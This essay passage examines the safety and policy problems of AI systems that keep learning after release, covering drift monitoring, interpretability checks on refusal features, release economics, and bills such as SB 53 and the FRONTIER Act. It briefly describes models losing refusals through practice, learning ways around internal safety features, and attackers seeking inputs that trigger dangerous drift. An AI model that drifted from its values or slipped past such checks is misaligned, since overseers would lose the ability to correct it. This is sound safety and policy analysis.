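Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system could change as it learns, as well as the version about to be released. Evaluators would run many copies through long periods of simulated work, some ordinary and some designed by attackers, and pause the learning at intervals to measure abilities and behaviour. They would use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will change. If the forecast became unreliable or alarming, the developer would pause the learning or roll it back.

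Parts of this are already possible. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets frozen models build up experience on harmless web and household tasks and compares how often they act unsafely before and after.

Tests on simulated user histories can miss rare outcomes. Suppose one in 10,000 user histories would lead a continually learning model into dangerous behaviour. A test with 1,000 simulated histories would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, but in a product with a million users it would occur about 100 times. Attackers would make this worse by deliberately searching for the rare histories that cause it.

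Forecasts of how a system will change as it learns may also fail because, as with long-range weather forecasts, small errors in measuring the starting state can grow. If tiny differences between two learners double every week, measuring a learner's state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only a little over three weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know whether real systems behave this way. They suggest that developers choose learning rules under which small differences shrink, and limit how much a system can learn before its next full test.

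Less demanding checks could run in between. Chan suggests classifiers that screen a model's activity during use, and consistency tests that need no fixed answer key. For example, a test could check that a self-driving car obeys traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. She doubts that either will be enough, since neither is enough for frozen models.

Barez hopes researchers could check a model's internal workings directly. If they knew the 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update that those features still worked, and perhaps notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* offers some support, since the changes in behaviour it measured came with matching changes inside the models. But researchers developed the methods for finding such features on frozen models.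 A model that learns continually might also keep all 50 features and learn a new way around them.

### Will early versions give warning?

The first systems that learn on the job will probably be weak, which may give developers time to find these problems. An agent that hands out refunds too freely, for example, costs its owner money, so the owner notices. Updating a model's weights separately for each user is also expensive, so companies may run a few shared or corporate versions, which would be easier to test than a billion personal ones.

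An agent that learns slowly can still drift quickly, though. Agents in the benchmarks described earlier often gained little skill from dozens of tasks, while Shao and colleagues' coding agent lost almost half of its refusals after three rounds of practice. Developers may also have little time to act on warnings. If automated research turns a weak learner into a strong one within a year, as some of the forecasts above imply, developers might have to rely on remedies tested only on the weak one.

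Continual learning could also help with safety. A developer that saw a system mishandle an unfamiliar situation could correct it at once, instead of waiting for the next model. A system that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest. But fast correction depends on the system learning values as reliably as it learns its job, and nobody has shown that it would.

### Keeping values fixed while knowledge changes

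The alternative to catching bad changes is to make them less likely. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes alignment training as something that developers would repeat throughout a model's life, minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}^{(t)}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{<t}) - \gamma\, M_{<t}$$

The first term measures how badly the model with weights θ meets people's current preferences. R measures how far its behaviour π_θ has moved from earlier behaviour that passed inspection, and M rewards it for retaining past examples of good conduct. Raising λ lowers the risk of drift but also makes the model slower to change, including corrections.

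Developers can also choose training examples that do less damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained models on 3,000 harmless examples out of 15,000, chosen by how strongly each would change the weights. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time after training on the examples with the weakest effect and 10.2% after training on those with a moderate effect. Truthfulness was also higher, at 50.2 against 42.5, and task performance fell by less than a point. But examples with a weak effect tend to be ones the model could nearly handle already. Titans, described earlier, does the reverse and stores the most from surprising inputs, as a good employee would.

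Patel compares the problem to bringing up children, who go out into the world and sometimes fall for drugs or a crazy ideology. Parents can't approve everything their children learn, so they try to instil enough common sense and decent values for the children to handle what they encounter. Chan similarly hopes that an AI's core values could change much more slowly than its beliefs about everyday facts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving the model a little training in good character every day, before the updated version goes back to work.

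Comparing continual learning to raising children makes AI look safer than it is in one respect. Children share their parents' human nature and grow up among people who push back when they go wrong, while a model that pools what its copies learn can pass one bad lesson to all of them overnight. But developers can do things that parents can't, such as testing a thousand copies of the same learner or restoring an earlier version. Commenting on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Herd wrote that since his original essay he had become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, but was still not very optimistic.

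## Release decisions and safety rules for a model that keeps changing

According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model on its own work for four months before releasing it in June 2026. If a model is frozen, the company mainly loses sales from a delay like that, but if the model learned from its users, the company would also lose four months of learning. A rival could then overtake it by releasing a weaker model sooner, because that model would already be collecting experience. In the audio version of his August 2026 essay, Patel said that such a delay "would just not be possible" for a company that wanted to stay competitive.

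### What a company loses by waiting

AI companies already have a reason to release models quickly. According to an argument Willison (2026) posted on his blog in June, they recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Learning from use would strengthen that reason, by how much depending on what a model can learn inside the company.

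If N copies learn in proportion to N^b, as Patel suspects, a month of internal use would teach a model this share of what a month of public use would:

$$\left(\frac{N_{\text{internal}}}{N_{\text{public}}}\right)^{b}$$

Suppose internal use is 1% of what public use would be. If b is 0.3, the share is 25%, so four months of internal use produce as much learning as one month of public use, and the delay loses three months of learning. If b is close to 1, four months of internal use produce only about a day's worth, and the loss is nearly as large as Patel says. His argument is therefore strongest if extra copies rarely repeat each other's lessons, which he doubts.

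The same formula makes a staged release attractive. If b is 0.3, a company that gave the model to a tenth of its customers would get half the learning of a full release, while everyone else waited for the tests to finish. Because lessons can carry over between models, the company could also train the new model on sessions from the older one it was still selling. But those sessions would teach the new model little about jobs that were too hard for the older one, and it would probably learn most from doing those jobs.

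A company that most wants its model to learn AI research might prefer to wait longer before releasing it, because its own researchers are probably the best teachers and a release would show rivals what the model can do. The developer in *AI 2027* keeps the model it trains daily to itself. Patel's prediction is a better fit for a company that sells AI office workers than for one that expects to automate its own research.

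### Does earlier release make people safer?

Outsiders know least about a model while a company uses it only internally. Release lets customers and independent researchers find faults that the company missed or kept quiet about. If the gap between internal use and release shrank from four months to two weeks, fewer powerful systems would operate in secret.

But testers do most of their work in those months. With a two-week gap, the company would have to finish a six-week evaluation after customers had started using the model. Even after an earlier release, the company would keep using the model on its own code, and any fault in the model would reach the public as well.

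Tests before release are less useful if the model changes every day, so a company that tested its model regularly after release would give up less safety by releasing it sooner. A company that dropped the early tests without replacing them would make everyone less safe. Competition gives companies a reason to release early but no similar reason to keep testing.

### Leads, lock-in and users' data

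In August, Patel predicted that learning from use would make it more valuable to be ahead, because the best model attracts the hardest work and the most useful feedback, and so improves fastest. This is in tension with his doubt, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that the first company to achieve continual learning would pull far ahead.

The two views can both be right, because rivals can copy a method but not the sessions a model has learned from. If b is 0.3, a company with ten times as many users as its rival would learn only twice as much, and the rival could catch up with a method that learned twice as much from the same sessions. If b is near 1, the larger company would learn about ten times as much, and a better method would rarely close the gap.

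Patel is more confident about lock-in. When he asked Dario Amodei how AI companies would make money, Amodei pointed to cloud computing, where providers sell similar services at high margins. Patel attributes those margins to how slow and expensive it is to move from one cloud to another, whereas changing AI models costs almost nothing. If models learned on the job, a customer who switched would lose whatever the old model had learned.

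The more an agent has learned, the more this discourages a customer from switching. In the invented example from the second section, an agent improved from 75 to 78 in six months, so its customer would gain by switching to any rival that started at 79. If the agent had improved from 60 to 90, as the human newcomer did, the customer would gain only from a rival that started above 90. Agents' gains so far have been modest, so they would give the agents' makers little hold over customers.

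AI companies have a commercial reason to store what a model learns on the job in its weights rather than in notes files, because customers can take notes files to a new supplier. Auditors and customers cannot read weights, so this works against one of the simplest safety measures, which is reading what the model has learned.

Patel expects large customers to see the trap and resist. He thinks AI companies will respond by subsidising customers who let the model train on their sessions, much as Google gives search away, and may withhold their best models from those who refuse. In the audio version, he said that offers to new users of coding tools already work this way. A hospital or law firm would then have to choose between protecting confidential information and getting the best model.

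He also expects AI systems to become more varied. He counts fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today, all trained on much the same data, and thinks different experience would make them diverge. Pooling lessons into one shared model would make them more alike again, so his predictions partly conflict, and an inspector might have to examine five systems or many thousands.

### What the rules cover

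Patel argues that many proposed laws are written as if a company finishes training a model, checks it and then releases it. He thinks it would be a mistake to lock in such rules now. If the government wants safety evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies. The laws and bills depend less on the moment of release than he suggests.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state's main law on advanced AI, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, so a four-month gap like the one before Mythos would normally include at least one. But the company writes the summary, the state keeps it confidential,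 and no inspector checks it.

Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A model that learned a little every day could therefore change a great deal without any one update requiring a report. The law does not make developers measure the total change since the last report.

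SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend warned that such thresholds would become less reliable once use could change a model's abilities, and cited SB 53 as an example. But the law does count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. This matters because, by Anthropic's account, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold. At the rate estimated earlier for learning from 100,000 copies, the updates alone would use 10^26 operations in one to three months. A model below the threshold would stay below it if it stored its lessons in notes, however much it learned.

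SB 53 may have another gap, because it does not treat a model as deployed if the developer gives it to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company that gave a learning model to selected customers mainly to collect what it learned from their use could argue that it had not deployed the model and owed no report. A court might reject this argument, since the customers would also be using the model for their own work.

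The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same exclusion but comes closer to Patel's inspections. Its July text would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risks, including those from internal use. That organisation would get access to the company's systems and staff and report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. It could choose to report more often if the risks were changing quickly.

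If a dangerous change is equally likely to happen on any day, the average wait until the next inspection is half the time between inspections. That is about two weeks with monthly inspections, six weeks with quarterly ones and three months under the bill's minimum.

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. Turning on continual learning would probably count, but the hundreds of daily updates that followed might not. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more precise criteria, and could close this gap by counting changes in a model's abilities as substantial modifications.

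*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Patel's objection applies most clearly to Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If a model changed every day, the approval would have to cover future versions that nobody had tested, or the company would need a new approval every day.

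The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let the government's AI testing centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues discuss this clause as a way to restrain AI that improves itself. The clause would also suit a model that learns on the job, because the centre could limit how much the model changed between full tests.

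Two narrower proposals deal with stopping a model. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), registered evaluators would assess each company periodically, but the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model became slightly more dangerous every day, officials might never have an obvious moment to act.

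| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a model that learns daily? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | Partly: quarterly summaries written by the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Mostly: outside assessments at least every six months in the July text |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes: evaluators on site and limits on growth in ability |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Poorly, if approval applies to one fixed version |
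| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes, but only for stopping it |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Partly: periodic evaluations, but a high bar for blocking |

External safety audits may start before Congress acts, because the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

European lawmakers considered learning systems earlier, in rules for products such as medical devices. *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI*, from the law firm Sidley, explains that existing device rules required an outside body to review a system again whenever retraining changed it substantially. A draft of the EU's AI Act would have waived the repeat review if the manufacturer had planned the changes and the original assessment had covered them. That could work for a scanner that adjusts to each hospital's images, but it would be much harder for a general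 agent, because nobody can list in advance what it might learn from a million users.

### Is it too early to write rules?

Past attempts to regulate AI give Patel some support. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU's AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the AI of the day, only to find that the technology had moved on. He thinks the computing thresholds in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would soon have become a problem too. The policy analyst Dean Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that rules shape what comes after them, so premature ones could bring about the outcomes they were meant to prevent.

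Yet Ball, who opposed SB 1047, supports SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing and lets them choose their methods, so it is less likely to lock in a bad method. The danger Patel describes is therefore much greater for a licence that depends on one set of tests than for regular reports.

Patel's alternative would also need a law, because inspectors need the power to enter a company and examine its systems. They also need time to learn how to do this. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, but Patel thinks models might improve mainly through experience by the end of 2027. If lawmakers waited to see how continual learning worked before writing a law, inspections could start years after such systems appeared.

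Delay has other drawbacks. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. A weak law can also be hard to replace, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, worries that passing Anthropic's draft would prevent stronger rules later.

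Congress could reduce the risk of outdated rules by letting a regulator revise the details. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring the Commerce Department to review its requirements for safety frameworks every year. But the department could only raise the computing threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold that cannot fall would leave out increasingly capable models.

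### Who answers for what users teach a model

The bills above mostly regulate developers, who today build the models and understand them best. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could shift control over a model's behavior to people without that expertise. He imagines a developer that takes care to keep its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and one insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the harm unintentionally and could not have tested for it, while the developer could test for it but did not cause it.

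This weakens rules for companies as well as rules for models, because a developer can follow every required procedure and still lose control of what its model becomes. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, for checks on individual customers' copies, and for limits on how developers let models change. Monitoring individual copies would mean watching how each customer uses its AI, which would reduce customers' privacy.

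The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the insurance case, the developer would probably have to pay for something a customer taught its model. Developers would then have a strong reason to limit what users can teach, but those limits would also make a model learn less about its job.
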